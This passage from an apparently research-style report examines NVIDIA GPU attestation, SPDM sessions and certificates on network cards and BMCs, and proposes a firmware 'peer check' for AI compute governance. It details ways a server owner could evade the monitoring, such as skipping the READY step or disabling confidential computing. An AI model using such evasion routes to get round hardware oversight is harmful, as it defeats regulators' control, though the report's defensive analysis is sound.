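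NVIDIA publishes the source code of its Linux kernel driver and some of its attestation tools, but the GPU's firmware and much of the software above the driver are closed. Gu and colleagues therefore had to study the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, mostly from the outside. They added code to the open driver to track what it sent to each part of the GPU, and loaded modified libraries to observe the closed software indirectly. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, papers and forum posts.

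Their server had two 84-core AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s. They gave each test CVM one H100 because confidential computing across several GPUs was not available on their server.

This method gives good evidence about what passes between the driver and the GPU, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the GPU. For example, NVIDIA assigns attestation to one of the GPU's security processors in a talk and to a different one in its patents. Gu and colleagues point out that this makes no difference to security, because the tenant has to trust both processors. But anyone adding a peer check would need to know which processor's firmware to change.

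### From power-on to a working GPU

Three small processors inside the H100 handle its security and management, separately from the cores that do the AI arithmetic:

- The *Foundation Security Processor* (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that follows.
- The *GPU System Processor* (GSP) manages the GPU and answers SPDM requests.
- The *Secure Processor*, known as SEC2, decrypts and checks incoming data. It probably also produces the attestation report.

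Some boards also have an *external root of trust*, a separate security chip that Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736. According to an NVIDIA engineer on the company's developer forum, the external chip starts first, if there is one, followed by the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. Altered FSP firmware would have to pass checks by both the external chip and unchangeable code in the FSP.

According to Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host processor. To go further it needs the driver, because the GSP's firmware comes with the driver. The remaining steps are:

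1. The driver places two firmware images in the server's memory, a small loader and the GSP's main firmware.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, hash, public key and signature.
3. The FSP copies the loader, checks its signature and starts it.
4. The loader copies the main firmware into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.

The H100 therefore already depends on something outside itself, because it cannot finish starting until a driver supplies the firmware it needs. But the FSP checks only the firmware, not who sent it, so anyone who can deliver images signed by NVIDIA can get the GPU working.

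The message in step 2 uses MCTP, the same format as the server's management traffic. The FSP can therefore exchange management-style messages before the GPU's main firmware runs, which makes it a plausible place to put a peer check. It currently uses these messages to receive firmware from the driver and to report or change settings.

### The security chip beside the GPU

The external root of trust is the clearest existing example of a separate chip that helps determine whether a GPU starts. NVIDIA controls this step because the chip checks the firmware for a valid signature and NVIDIA does the signing. The server's owner can at most choose among the signed versions that rollback protection allows.

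The GPU probably does not check the chip in return. The engineer says the chip comes first only "if present", so the FSP must be able to start without it on at least some boards.

The chip could identify itself to the GPU on request. According to NVIDIA's attestation documentation for its networking products, all of the company's external roots of trust have DICE certificates that chain to an NVIDIA root, and it does not support certificates from anyone else. Other devices can request the chain with SPDM's GET_CERTIFICATE message. A GPU would need only that root as a trust anchor to check such a chip.

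However, the chip checks firmware, and proof that the chip was present would not show that an approved BMC or NIC was present too.

### An encrypted session that start-up depends on

When confidential computing is on, the driver (the requester) opens an SPDM session with the GSP (the responder) before the GSP's main firmware starts. They agree on a secret and derive 44 keys from it: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the *copy engines*, which move data in and out of the GPU's memory. *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, explains that the session comes first because the driver encrypts every later start-up command, so "pretty much everything relies on SPDM".

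With confidential computing on, the GPU also stops the host from reading most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the 16-megabyte region of control registers that an H100 exposes to the host, four bytes at a time. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 reads did, about 0.02%, and nearly all the rest returned zero. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 registers do, and the researchers ask it to explain why they need to stay visible.

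The GPU can similarly place part of its memory off limits to the host. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) by Gu, Stephen and colleagues, an earlier version of the study, gives 90% as an example. SEC2 can also reset the GPU. It deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it again, so a new tenant has to open a new session.

An H100 in this mode can already refuse commands from outside the session, which is close to what a peer check needs. SEC2 checks a keyed hash on incoming commands before it executes them, and only a party to the session has the key.

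The protection still has gaps. The driver encrypts the contents of its messages to the GSP but leaves most of their control data readable. Gu and colleagues warn that someone who controls the host could alter this data to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They reported this and their other findings to NVIDIA. They could not see how CUDA, NVIDIA's closed software for running programs on its GPUs, protects the work it submits. A peer check that unlocked the GPU over the same channel would have to prevent anyone from repeating an old unlock message.

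### Does the GPU check the driver?

To support a peer check, this session would have to authenticate the other side to the GPU. An ordinary SPDM exchange would not do that, but NVIDIA's driver contains code for mutual authentication.

NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, the driver file that sets up the session, includes code that takes effect only if NVIDIA builds the driver with a mutual-authentication option turned on. With that option on, the driver fetches a certificate chain for itself, puts it in slot 0, and declares that it supports mutual authentication and encapsulated requests. If it cannot find a chain, it abandons the session.

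NVIDIA very probably builds the driver with this option on. NVIDIA's *nvspdm rmconfig*, a file of build settings, includes the comment "Enable mutual authentication and encapsulated process both". It also turns on only one type of RSA signature, RSA-PSS with 3,072-bit keys. The session code assigns this type to the driver's own signatures, whereas the GPU signs with the P-384 elliptic curve. Two more driver files, NVIDIA's *internal crypt lib* and *libspdm rsa ext*, provide for a function that creates RSA-PSS signatures. A driver that only checked the GPU's signatures would not need this function.

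The driver can answer a request for proof, but the GPU's closed firmware controls whether the GPU makes one. NVIDIA would have had little reason to write the driver code that answers these requests unless at least some GPU firmware makes them.

It is harder to tell whose key the driver signs with, because the session code gets the certificates from a separate function. NVIDIA may ship the same key with every copy of the driver, in which case the GPU can verify only that the other side has NVIDIA's driver or a key copied from it. Alternatively, each machine may have its own key, which someone would have to create and certify during setup.

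Two clues suggest a shared key. When the session code requests the certificates, it specifies the GPU and the session but nothing that identifies the host. And since anyone can download the driver, NVIDIA has no obvious point at which to certify a particular machine. Neither clue is conclusive, and the function that supplies the certificates could still look up the machine's identity.

Even a separate key for each machine would be weak evidence if the owner is dishonest. The driver's cryptographic code uses the Linux kernel's cryptographic software, so the private key is presumably in memory that the kernel can read. A server's owner controls its kernel and could copy the key to another machine. In the hospital's case, the CVM hides the key from the cloud company, but an owner who also runs the CVM can read everything in it.

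The key would in any case belong to software on the host processor. No BMC, NIC or DPU takes part in the exchange.

Exchanging certificates also achieves nothing unless somebody checks them. When the GPU sends its certificate chain, the driver passes it to a function that does nothing except report success. According to a comment in the code, a separate verifier is responsible for checking the chain. This is reasonable for the hospital, which can wait for the verifier's result before it sends any records. If the GPU's firmware handled the driver's certificate in the same way, with no later check, the GPU would accept a certificate that anyone could have made.

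### Heartbeats, and room for a second session

The driver's code also includes SPDM's heartbeat. The GPU sends a proposed interval, and the driver reports an error if it differs from the expected value. NVIDIA therefore already uses the kind of regular signal that a peer check would need after start-up. The GPU's firmware determines what happens when the heartbeats stop, so the driver's code does not show whether the GPU would stop working.

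NVIDIA limits the driver to one session at a time. A GPU under a peer check would need two sessions at once, one with the driver and one with the BMC. Since the limit applies to the driver, it is unclear whether the GPU could hold both.

The driver also does not allow sessions that use pre-shared keys. This does not rule out the flaw that Cremers and colleagues found, because the flaw depends on the settings of the responder, which here is the GPU.

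### A fused key and five certificates

The GPU's proof of its identity is much stronger than any proof the driver can give. NVIDIA burns a unique *device identity key* into the GPU's fuses during manufacture, and according to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2 can read it. At start-up the GPU also derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, much as in DICE.

A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA:

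| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key for checking the report; the device identity key signs it |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies one physical GPU |
| Provisioner | Driver | Identifies the NVIDIA authority that certified the GPU |
| Model | Driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
| Root | The verifier's own copy | Serves as the trust anchor |

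The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it and uses its own copy. Otherwise an attacker could alter the driver to supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. The verifier then checks the signatures and uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

A regulator with NVIDIA's root certificate and a way to reach the GPU could already use this system to tell a genuine H100 from an imitation and to distinguish individual H100s.

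### The 64-record report

Once the chain passes, the verifier requests the attestation report, which the GPU signs with its attestation key. The report contains 64 records. Each gives the format and size of a measurement and the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A further block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware.

The verifier evaluates the report in four steps:

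1. It checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate.
2. It reads the two version numbers and downloads the matching reference files from NVIDIA.
3. It checks NVIDIA's signatures on those files, again starting from its own copy of a root certificate.
4. It compares every record with the values that the files allow. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

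The verifier can run inside the CVM, as it did in the H100 study, or the tenant can use NVIDIA's remote attestation service. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the statements that these tools produce about a GPU, including an overall true-or-false result, the issuer's name, and the nonce from the request.

In standard attestation terms, the GPU is the attester, the tenant is the relying party, and NVIDIA is both the endorser and the supplier of reference values. The verifier is a program on a full Linux system, and it uses an internet connection to look up revoked certificates and fetch reference files. In a peer check, the GPU would have to do similar work, but it has no internet connection of its own. To check a BMC as thoroughly, it would have to store the reference values in advance or depend on the host or the BMC to carry its requests.

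### A modified driver that still passed

The attestation report identifies a driver version, and the verifier compares "driver" measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. In a post on NVIDIA's forum titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that this comparison still passed with a modified driver. The developer had compiled and loaded an altered version of NVIDIA's kernel module for another purpose, and was surprised by the result.

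The "driver" measurements most likely cover firmware that comes in the driver package and runs on the GPU. The GPU loads that firmware, so it can hash it, but it has no comparable way to hash the kernel module, which runs on the host processor. One developer's post is weak evidence, but the result fits Gu and colleagues' account, in which the GPU measures only itself.

The host processor is better placed to detect the change. AMD's and Intel's processors can attest the CVM, and a careful tenant checks that evidence alongside the GPU's, but both sets of evidence go to the tenant. Intel's proposed Attested SPDM would send the processor's evidence to the accelerator, but nothing in the H100's start-up does this.

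A successful GPU attestation therefore shows nothing about the rest of the server. If the GPU's report does not reveal a change in its own driver, it will not reveal that someone has replaced the BMC's firmware or removed the network card.

### The ready setting and who controls it

In confidential computing mode, the GPU accepts the tenant's work only after a setting called READY is turned on, which the tenant can do once attestation succeeds. Of everything in NVIDIA's design, this looks most like a peer check, because the GPU has power and working firmware but stays idle until someone approves it.

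The GPU, though, receives the approval only as an instruction, without a signed verdict that it could check. In Gu and colleagues' account, the verifier reports its result to the tenant, who then chooses whether to make the GPU ready.

This is enough for the hospital, which would only endanger its own records by skipping the verification. But an owner who wants to escape a monitoring rule has a reason to skip it. They could start a CVM on their own server, act as their own tenant, and declare the GPU ready even if verification failed. If the driver rather than the GPU enforces the wait, an altered driver could also remove the wait, and the forum case suggests that the GPU's attestation would not reveal the change.

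The owner can also avoid the READY setting by turning confidential computing off. The Linux kernel documentation lists the mode among the GPU's "knobs", settings that an administrator can change without new firmware. Each knob has one value for the current boot and a stored value for later boots, so a change takes effect at the next reset. The attacker that Gu and colleagues consider can change these settings through host software or the BMC.

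NVIDIA addresses this problem by including the settings in the attestation report. If the cloud company turned the protection off, the hospital would see the change and withhold its records, but the GPU would still work for anyone else. The design relies on a tenant who wants the protection and can leave if it is turned off. A governance scheme may have no such tenant, because the owner often runs its own models, so a peer check would need a setting that the owner could not change.

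### Blackwell and accelerators from other makers

These features are fairly new. An undated reply to the NVIDIA forum question *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* describes SPDM on the earlier Ampere generation as little more than a proof of concept. When it was written, only Hopper GPUs effectively offered attestation. *Hopper/Blackwell: select FSP Chain of Trust version*, a 2026 Linux kernel patch, supports the FSP on Hopper and Blackwell and marks it as absent on Turing, Ampere and Ada. The A100, an Ampere GPU, therefore lacks the processor that anchors the H100's start-up.

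Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, keeps the same general arrangement, and the Linux kernel documentation gives a single start-up sequence for both. NVIDIA's *Trusted computing solutions release notes* list confidential computing support for Hopper's H100, H200, H20 and H800 and for Blackwell's B200. In the mode they describe for Hopper, each confidential virtual machine (CVM) gets one GPU, and one server can host several CVMs.

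Gu and colleagues found in the driver's code that, on Blackwell, SEC2 can also start the GSP, much as the FSP does on Hopper. They take this as a sign that NVIDIA is moving early security work into SEC2. If so, a peer check written for the FSP on one generation might need rewriting for the next. The change moves work between processors inside the GPU and does not make the GPU check any part outside it.

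The H100 findings may not apply to Rubin (the generation after Blackwell) or to accelerators from AMD, Intel and Google, because each has its own start-up firmware and its maker decides what that firmware checks. Shared specifications are a better guide to what the makers have in common. In Blocker and colleagues' specification, the BMC checks the accelerator. The exception is Intel's unbuilt design, in which the accelerator checks its host.

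Academic designs also mostly follow the usual direction. Gu and colleagues mention SAGE, in which a protected program on an Intel processor verifies a GPU. Graviton's developers proposed changes to the part of the GPU that processes commands, but they could test the idea only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is closed. Researchers have been able to customise the hardware of less common accelerators. A third party adding a peer check to an NVIDIA GPU would also face closed hardware, so NVIDIA would almost certainly have to do the work.

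### Who proves what to whom

The table covers NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, with the BMC's check taken from Blocker and colleagues' specification.

| Step | Evidence | Who checks it | Who controls the step | What the GPU learns about the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External chip checks the FSP's firmware | NVIDIA's signature | External chip | NVIDIA | Probably nothing |
| FSP starts the GSP | NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware | FSP, then the loader | NVIDIA | Nothing about the sender |
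| Driver opens an SPDM session | GPU's certificates and signature | Driver, with the certificates left to the verifier | Whoever can turn confidential computing on or off | At most, that the driver has an accepted key |
| GPU attests | GPU's identity, firmware and settings | Verifier in the CVM or at NVIDIA | Tenant | Nothing |
| Host processor attests the CVM | State of the CVM and its platform | Tenant | Tenant | Nothing |
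| Tenant makes the GPU ready | None | Nobody | Tenant | Nothing |
| BMC checks the GPU | GPU's identity and firmware | BMC | Server's operator | Nothing |

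## What BMCs, NICs and DPUs can prove about themselves

An NVIDIA GPU can prove its own identity and firmware, but it receives almost no information about the parts around it. A peer check would require one of those parts to have a key the GPU can trust and useful measurements to sign with it. NVIDIA's network cards come closest to meeting these requirements. BMCs are harder to judge because the chip that signs the evidence is usually not the chip that runs the BMC's software.

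### Six certificates on a network card

Recent NVIDIA network cards have DICE identities. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* and NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describe the same chain of six certificates, which a card returns when another device sends SPDM's GET_CERTIFICATE request:

| Certificate | Where it comes from | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | The card's firmware image | Connect the card to NVIDIA |
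| L4 | NVIDIA writes it to protected memory during production | Probably identifies the individual card |
| L5 | The card creates it at start-up | Contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware |
| L6 | The card creates it at start-up | Contains a hash of the runtime firmware; its private key signs the measurements |

A GPU could check the whole chain with its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, then compare the hashes in L5 and L6 with an approved list.

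Those two certificate hashes most likely cover only the firmware of the Platform Security Controller, a small processor that handles the card's security. NVIDIA uses the terms "first mutable code" and "runtime firmware" for that controller in its list of BlueField-3 measurements. The firmware that moves network traffic has its own entry in the measurement report, so a GPU would have to request that report as well to check it.

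The GPU would also need to handle different certificate formats. Each extra field in a certificate has a number that software uses to determine how to read it. BlueField-3 follows an early Trusted Computing Group draft and puts its hashes under a number that the group has since reserved for another kind of data. ConnectX-9 uses a different number. A GPU that recognised only one number could reject a genuine card.

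### What the cards measure

NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists 11 items. Three are firmware hashes, one each for the security controller, the network functions and the Arm cores (the general-purpose processors that make the card a DPU). Six are hashes of rollback counters and security settings, and the last two identify the report format and the type of device.

NVIDIA publishes reference values for the firmware hashes but not for the six hashes of counters and settings, which are specific to each card. A GPU could record those six values when a technician installs the card and check for later changes, but it could not independently verify that the first values were good.

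None of the 11 items covers the operating system on the Arm cores or the programs running there, unless NVIDIA means more by "ARM firmware" than the term suggests. This is a serious gap, because a monitoring program on a DPU would most naturally run on those cores. If the owner logged in and stopped the program, the card's report would probably stay the same.

A ConnectX-9 has no such operating system, so its firmware hashes cover more of what the card does. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* also lists separate hashes for NVIDIA's settings and the server maker's, along with the firmware's security versions and the lowest versions the card will accept. A GPU could use those lowest versions to check whether the owner could reinstall an old, flawed release.

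The ConnectX-9 report also shows whether a *debug token* is in use or has been applied since the last reset. A debug token is a permission that unlocks debugging functions or special debug firmware, and NVIDIA's reference value requires that there be none. A GPU should require this too, because debug access could let an owner change the card's behaviour after it had taken its measurements.

### A card that can answer but not open a session

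The GPU still has to obtain this evidence. NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* documents support for SPDM 1.1, with commands to fetch certificates, challenge the card and request signed measurements. It lists no key exchange, mutual authentication, encapsulated requests or heartbeats, although SPDM 1.1 defines all of them. The firmware might support more than the documentation lists, but a GPU maker could not rely on that.

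These cards therefore can't use the kind of session in which a BMC, as the requester, proves its identity to a GPU. The GPU would have to be the requester, fetch the card's certificate chain and request signed measurements.

The card already has the functions for this exchange, so most of the new code would be in the GPU. In an earlier version of its documentation, NVIDIA expects the request to come from the platform's BMC or root of trust, which it says is usually the host BMC. But a card without mutual authentication cannot check the requester's identity, so it should respond to a GPU just as it does to a BMC.

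Without a session, the GPU couldn't use heartbeats and would have to send a new nonce every few minutes to detect that the card was gone. This would take more computation, but each answer would be stronger evidence than a heartbeat.

NVIDIA's list also omits the ability to take fresh measurements on request, so the hashes might date from the card's last start. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, requires fresh measurements and SPDM 1.2 or later from devices that use SPDM (Palmer, Edery and colleagues, 2023, *Attestation of System Components v1.1*). ConnectX-9 may already support SPDM 1.2 or later, because NVIDIA's description of its measurements explains how the report changes under those versions. But the Open Compute Project does not require key exchange or mutual authentication, so even a compliant card from another maker might lack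 them.

The GPU also needs a way to exchange messages with the card. According to NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0*, ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 all accept SPDM over MCTP, the management message format that the GPU's start-up processor also uses. The BMC manages the MCTP network in a typical server, so the GPU's attestation request might pass through it. A compromised BMC could block the request and leave the GPU locked, but it could not forge the card's signature.

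### The chip that signs for the BMC

A BMC usually keeps its firmware in a separate flash chip, and many BMC processors have no root of trust that could sign evidence about that firmware. Server makers can add an external root of trust, like the chip that checks firmware on some GPU boards. NVIDIA documents such an arrangement for its GB200 rack switch trays, which hold the NVLink switches that connect the GPUs.

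According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, the BMC's root-of-trust chip has its own private key and a certificate chain from NVIDIA. It measures the BMC's firmware image and answers SPDM 1.1 requests. Similar chips cover the switches, the host processor's start-up firmware and a programmable logic chip. The private key stays in the root-of-trust chip, so an attacker who takes over the BMC's software cannot use the key to sign false measurements.

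An administrator gets the evidence through the BMC:

1. The administrator logs in to the BMC's Redfish interface and sends a nonce.
2. The BMC sends an SPDM request to the root-of-trust chip.
3. The chip signs its measurements together with the nonce.
4. The BMC stores the result, and the administrator downloads it.

The BMC therefore requests even the evidence about its own firmware. It could withhold the result but could not alter it without invalidating the signature. NVIDIA also offers a command-line method in which the nonce is optional. If the administrator omits it, the BMC generates one, and the administrator can no longer rule out an old answer.

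The chip signs a statement about the flash, which leaves three things unproved. The firmware may change between the check and its use, so Palmer and colleagues say that a device must validate it on every read. Even if the BMC loaded the right image, an attacker might have broken into the running software since then. And because the root-of-trust chip is a separate processor, its signature does not prove that the BMC's own processor is running. A GPU connected directly to the chip might receive a correct answer while the BMC was idle.

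The BMC's software also has no key of its own here. If the GPU tried to open an encrypted session with the monitoring program on the BMC, the certificate would identify the root-of-trust chip, not the program. The chip could sign a temporary key for the BMC, as in the adaptation of Intel's Attested SPDM, but NVIDIA lists only the BMC image as what the chip attests.

Routine updates would also cause failed checks. The BMC has two flash copies of its firmware, and the chip measures both. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* gives the same expected value for each copy because it describes the stable state, in which they match. If an update changed one copy before the other, the comparison would fail. The BMC's update package also contains an image for the programmable logic chip, and the firmware and this image usually have to change together to match NVIDIA's reference file. An administrator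 can wait and repeat a failed check, but a GPU under a peer check might stop in the middle of a training run.

A BlueField-3 has both arrangements on one card. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* lists an internal root of trust that reports on the Arm cores and network functions, and an external one that reports on the card's own BMC. A GPU would have to check both to get evidence about the whole card.

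Newer BMC chips may not need the separate signer. The *AST2700 Enablement Guide*, an unofficial tutorial by michaeltien8901, describes ASPEED's AST2700 as having a built-in root of trust called Caliptra. The CHIPS Alliance, which publishes Caliptra's design, says Caliptra can sign for an SPDM responder running on the same chip's main processor. This would tie the evidence more closely to the chip that runs the BMC software.

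### Software that could answer a GPU

The hardware keys are useful only if a program on the peer can answer the GPU. Most open-source SPDM work covers the opposite case, in which a server checks its devices.

OpenBMC's design document *redfish spdm attestation* aims to let administrators remotely verify the identity and integrity of devices, but progress has been slow. Ed Tanous wrote an early patch for the web interface, but OpenBMC's review system later marked the patch as abandoned. In *bmcweb ComponentIntegrity routes for SPDM attestation*, Tanous (2026) recalled writing it in about 25 minutes during a meeting about how difficult the feature would be, and knew of nobody who had continued the work.

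Microsoft engineer Gary Beihl offered to take it over and tested the rest of the system on an emulated AST2600. Beihl (2026), in *SPDM attestation E2E findings from Renode testing*, ran 14 scenarios, including a device with the wrong key and one that disconnected partway through. The code under review fetched a device's certificate but never sent CHALLENGE, so a device could have passed with a copy of another device's certificate. The code also had no function for checking the certificate chain. Beihl added the missing challenge and a temporary check that accepts any valid chain, but advised that production systems use a fixed trust anchor. The BMC is always the requester in these tests, so even a finished version would not let the BMC answer a GPU.

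The Linux kernel also matters, because OpenBMC runs on Linux and DPUs often do. Kernel developers have considered having devices check their host. Cameron (2023), in *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing*, asked why a device should trust its host and noted that some uses need mutual authentication. Wunner (2024), in *PCI device authentication*, renamed parts of a proposed SPDM library to leave room for responder support.

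That support had not arrived by mid-2026. *PCI Device Authentication & Encryption* (Poirier, 2025) reported that Linux 6.19 would include a framework for connecting devices to protected virtual machines, but without device authentication. *Rust implementation of SPDM* (Francis, 2026) then proposed the smallest useful requester, which treats each device as untrusted until it passes authentication. The requester reports to other software only that a device is "authenticated", and does not yet share certificates or evidence. In Francis's February 2026 draft, it declares support for certificates and challenges but not for mutual authentication. Francis posted a revised series in June.

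OpenPRoT, the open-source firmware for a server's root of trust, is a better fit because it can both send and answer attestation requests. OpenPRoT's *SPDM* requires SPDM 1.2 or later, with support for certificates, challenges and fresh measurements, but makes key exchange and encapsulated requests optional. If a server maker ran OpenPRoT on the BMC's root-of-trust chip, a GPU could obtain a recent signed report using only the required features. The quality of that report would still depend on the chip, because OpenPRoT leaves key protection and the certificate chain's structure to the hardware maker.

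### Whose certificate should the GPU accept?

How much a valid certificate proves depends on who issued it. NVIDIA issues the default chain for its network cards, in slot 0, but BlueField-3 and ConnectX-9 also let customers install their own chains in other slots. The external root-of-trust chips accept only NVIDIA's certificates. BlueField's Redfish interface offers only slot 0, so a GPU that needed a customer chain would have to request it from the card directly over SPDM.

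A draft specification from the Open Compute Project gives two reasons why a data-centre operator might want to issue its own certificates. One root is simpler to manage than a dozen when equipment comes from many makers, and if a maker's root key later leaks, the operator can keep relying on certificates it issued before the leak. The draft allows several issuers to certify the same device, so a regulator could be one of them.

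If an issuer certifies a device key that depends on the first changeable firmware, the certificate stops working when that firmware changes. A regulator could therefore certify only cards with approved firmware, and the GPU would need the regulator's root but no list of hashes for that firmware. The certificate works again if the owner reinstalls the old version, so to withdraw approval permanently, the regulator would need a revocation list and a way to deliver it to the GPU.

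The regulator must also be sure that it is certifying a real device. SPDM's GET_CSR command requests a certificate signing request from a device, but the device signs it only with the key to be certified, so a program on a laptop could generate a key and produce an equally valid request. The draft adds a second signature, from a key that an earlier certificate ties to the device, and a nonce to prevent replay. Its sections on requesting and installing the certificates are unfinished.

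The GPU must not accept a root that the owner controls. Otherwise the owner could certify a key held by an ordinary program, and the GPU would treat that program as an approved BMC. An owner who can write to the certificate slots could still delete the regulator's chain, but that would only lock the owner's own GPUs.

Owner-signed firmware causes a different problem. Palmer and colleagues let a device's owner install an update key, which controls the list of keys that may sign the device's firmware. The maker then vouches for the hardware, while the owner decides what runs on it. A BMC built this way could start firmware the owner had modified, pass secure boot and truthfully attest to that firmware. A GPU that checked only the maker's certificate would accept the BMC.

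To fix this, the GPU would also have to check the firmware hash or the key that approved the firmware, which Palmer and colleagues allow a device to record. But a cloud company that builds its own BMC firmware would then need outside approval for every release.

### Ranking the three peers

| | NIC (ConnectX-8 or ConnectX-9) | DPU (BlueField-3) | BMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Strong: NVIDIA certifies the card | Strong: NVIDIA certifies the card | Varies by server; usually identifies a separate chip |
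| Evidence | Best: covers the firmware and, on ConnectX-9, settings and debug access | Good for firmware, but probably omits the operating system and programs | Weakest: covers the stored image |
| Independence from the owner | Best: no operating system for the owner to control | Good for network firmware, poor for programs on the Arm cores | Poor if the owner can sign firmware |
| Closeness to the GPU's data | Best: carries traffic between servers | Depends on the server | Outside the data path |

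The NIC ranks first on all four counts, tied with the DPU on identity. NVIDIA makes both the NIC and the GPU, so it could put its own root in the GPU without negotiating with other companies. In the DGX B300, the ConnectX-8 cards also connect directly to the GPUs over PCIe.

The DPU comes second overall, but its position depends on where the monitoring function runs. If the function were part of the network firmware, the DPU would be nearly as good as a NIC. If it ran on the Arm cores, the owner could probably change it without affecting the evidence, and a BMC with firmware locked by its maker would be more trustworthy. The DPU's position also varies between servers, as the DGX B300 and Lenovo's machines show.

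The BMC comes last, but almost every AI server has one, and it already has a management connection to the GPUs. The NIC's closeness to the data matters mainly for work spread across several servers. An owner whose model fits in a single server may hardly use the cluster network.

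## The case for adding a peer check by firmware update

NVIDIA has already sold Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that check firmware signatures, use SPDM and wait for external firmware at start-up. Its network cards can prove which firmware they are running. A firmware update might combine these features into a peer check, whereas new chips would take years to design and more years to replace the old ones.

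Petrie and Aarne expect owners to build massive data centres between 2025 and 2030, and think developers may still use the same hardware after that. So they wanted their own safeguards ready by 2027. That year is about to begin. A chip whose design starts now will miss the target, but a firmware update might miss it by much less.

### Turning a network card or BMC into a monitor

Petrie and Aarne's system has two parts. A *guarantee processor* checks how a developer uses an accelerator, and a *secure enclosure* protects it from tampering. To save time, the guarantee processor could be an existing component with new firmware, or a replacement that fits the same slot.

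They consider the NIC the most promising choice for an outside developer. A ConnectX-8 has programmable processors and encryption hardware, and can read the GPU's memory directly. NICs are also replaceable. Amazon, for example, fits its own in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. A BMC module would be easier to change because the GPUs' speed hardly depends on it. But the module sits off the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

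However, the owner could put the old card or module back. Petrie and Aarne propose addressing this risk of decoupling by retrofitting an enclosure as well. They estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that deployment would be possible in one to three years. But a seal only helps if someone inspects it, and the GPUs would keep working until then.

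Unplugging the monitor would stop the GPUs, so a peer check would work without an inspector. The GPU's half of the check would run on the GPU itself, where signals are harder to tamper with, according to Petrie and Aarne. They also suggest GPU firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the maker or a regulator. With a peer check, the authorisation would come from a part in the same server instead.

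### A design built from documented parts

Nobody appears to have published a complete design for a peer check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the hardware proposals in the governance literature into 20 mechanisms. It describes three designs for metering computation on the chip: thousands of small locks spread across the chip, a guarantee processor in an enclosure, and the chip's existing performance counters. None of the three has the GPU require proof from a NIC or BMC.

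The design below therefore combines documented parts in a way that nobody is known to have built or tested. On Ansari's feasibility scale, it would rank as "requires R&D", the level for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

The design uses an NVIDIA network card as the peer because these cards provide the best evidence and NVIDIA makes both the card and the GPU. The check runs just before the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. The Secure Processor (SEC2) helps enforce the check.

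| Step | GPU processor | Is existing hardware known to allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Install a trust anchor | FSP | Very likely, since NVIDIA can sign new FSP firmware |
| 2. Enrol a peer | FSP | Very likely for any approved model; unknown for one named unit or a shared key |
| 3. Challenge the peer at boot | FSP | Partly: the FSP exchanges messages with the driver, but is not known to question other devices |
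| 4. Check the peer's firmware hashes | FSP | Probably: the FSP already checks signed firmware |
| 5. Open a session | GSP | Known with the driver in confidential computing mode; unknown with a peer |
| 6. Renew the permission to work | GSP | Unknown, though the driver's code supports heartbeats |
| 7. Stop or slow work | GSP, with SEC2 | Unknown for a job that is already running |

### Choosing which peers to accept

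The GPU needs a trust anchor that the owner cannot change. NVIDIA could put it in the FSP's firmware, where NVIDIA's signature would protect it. A list supplied by the driver would be much weaker. Intel treats a host-supplied list as untrusted and requires the system to record it so that a remote verifier can see which list was used. A GPU acting alone has no remote verifier to catch a bad list.

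Memory could be a constraint. NVIDIA's driver settings allow one root certificate and a chain of at most 4,096 bytes. If the GPU's firmware has the same limits, the six certificates from a network card would have to average less than 700 bytes each. NVIDIA could raise the size limit if the processor has memory to spare.

Enrolment determines which peers the GPU accepts. The simplest rule is to accept any card of an approved model. The GPU then needs only the root certificate and a list of approved firmware, so every GPU can run the same image, and a technician can replace a broken card without asking anyone. The drawback is that the GPU would also accept a genuine card in another server if the owner can relay its answers.

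Alternatively, the GPU could accept only one specific device. For an NVIDIA network card, it could store a hash of the L4 certificate, which probably identifies the individual card. A data centre with 1,000 servers, each containing eight GPUs and eight network cards, would need approval for 8,000 pairings, plus another 160 a year if 2% of the cards failed annually. NVIDIA or a regulator would have to approve them, because an owner who could approve pairings could choose any card.

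Each GPU would also have to keep a record of its pairing while switched off. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU can store its confidential computing setting in an EEPROM, a small rewritable memory chip attached to the GPU. The pairing record could go there too, protected by a key that the GPU derives from its fused secret. The owner couldn't forge a record, but could copy the EEPROM before a change and later restore the old contents. Recording each change in fuses would prevent this, but NVIDIA has not said whether deployed GPUs have spare fuses.

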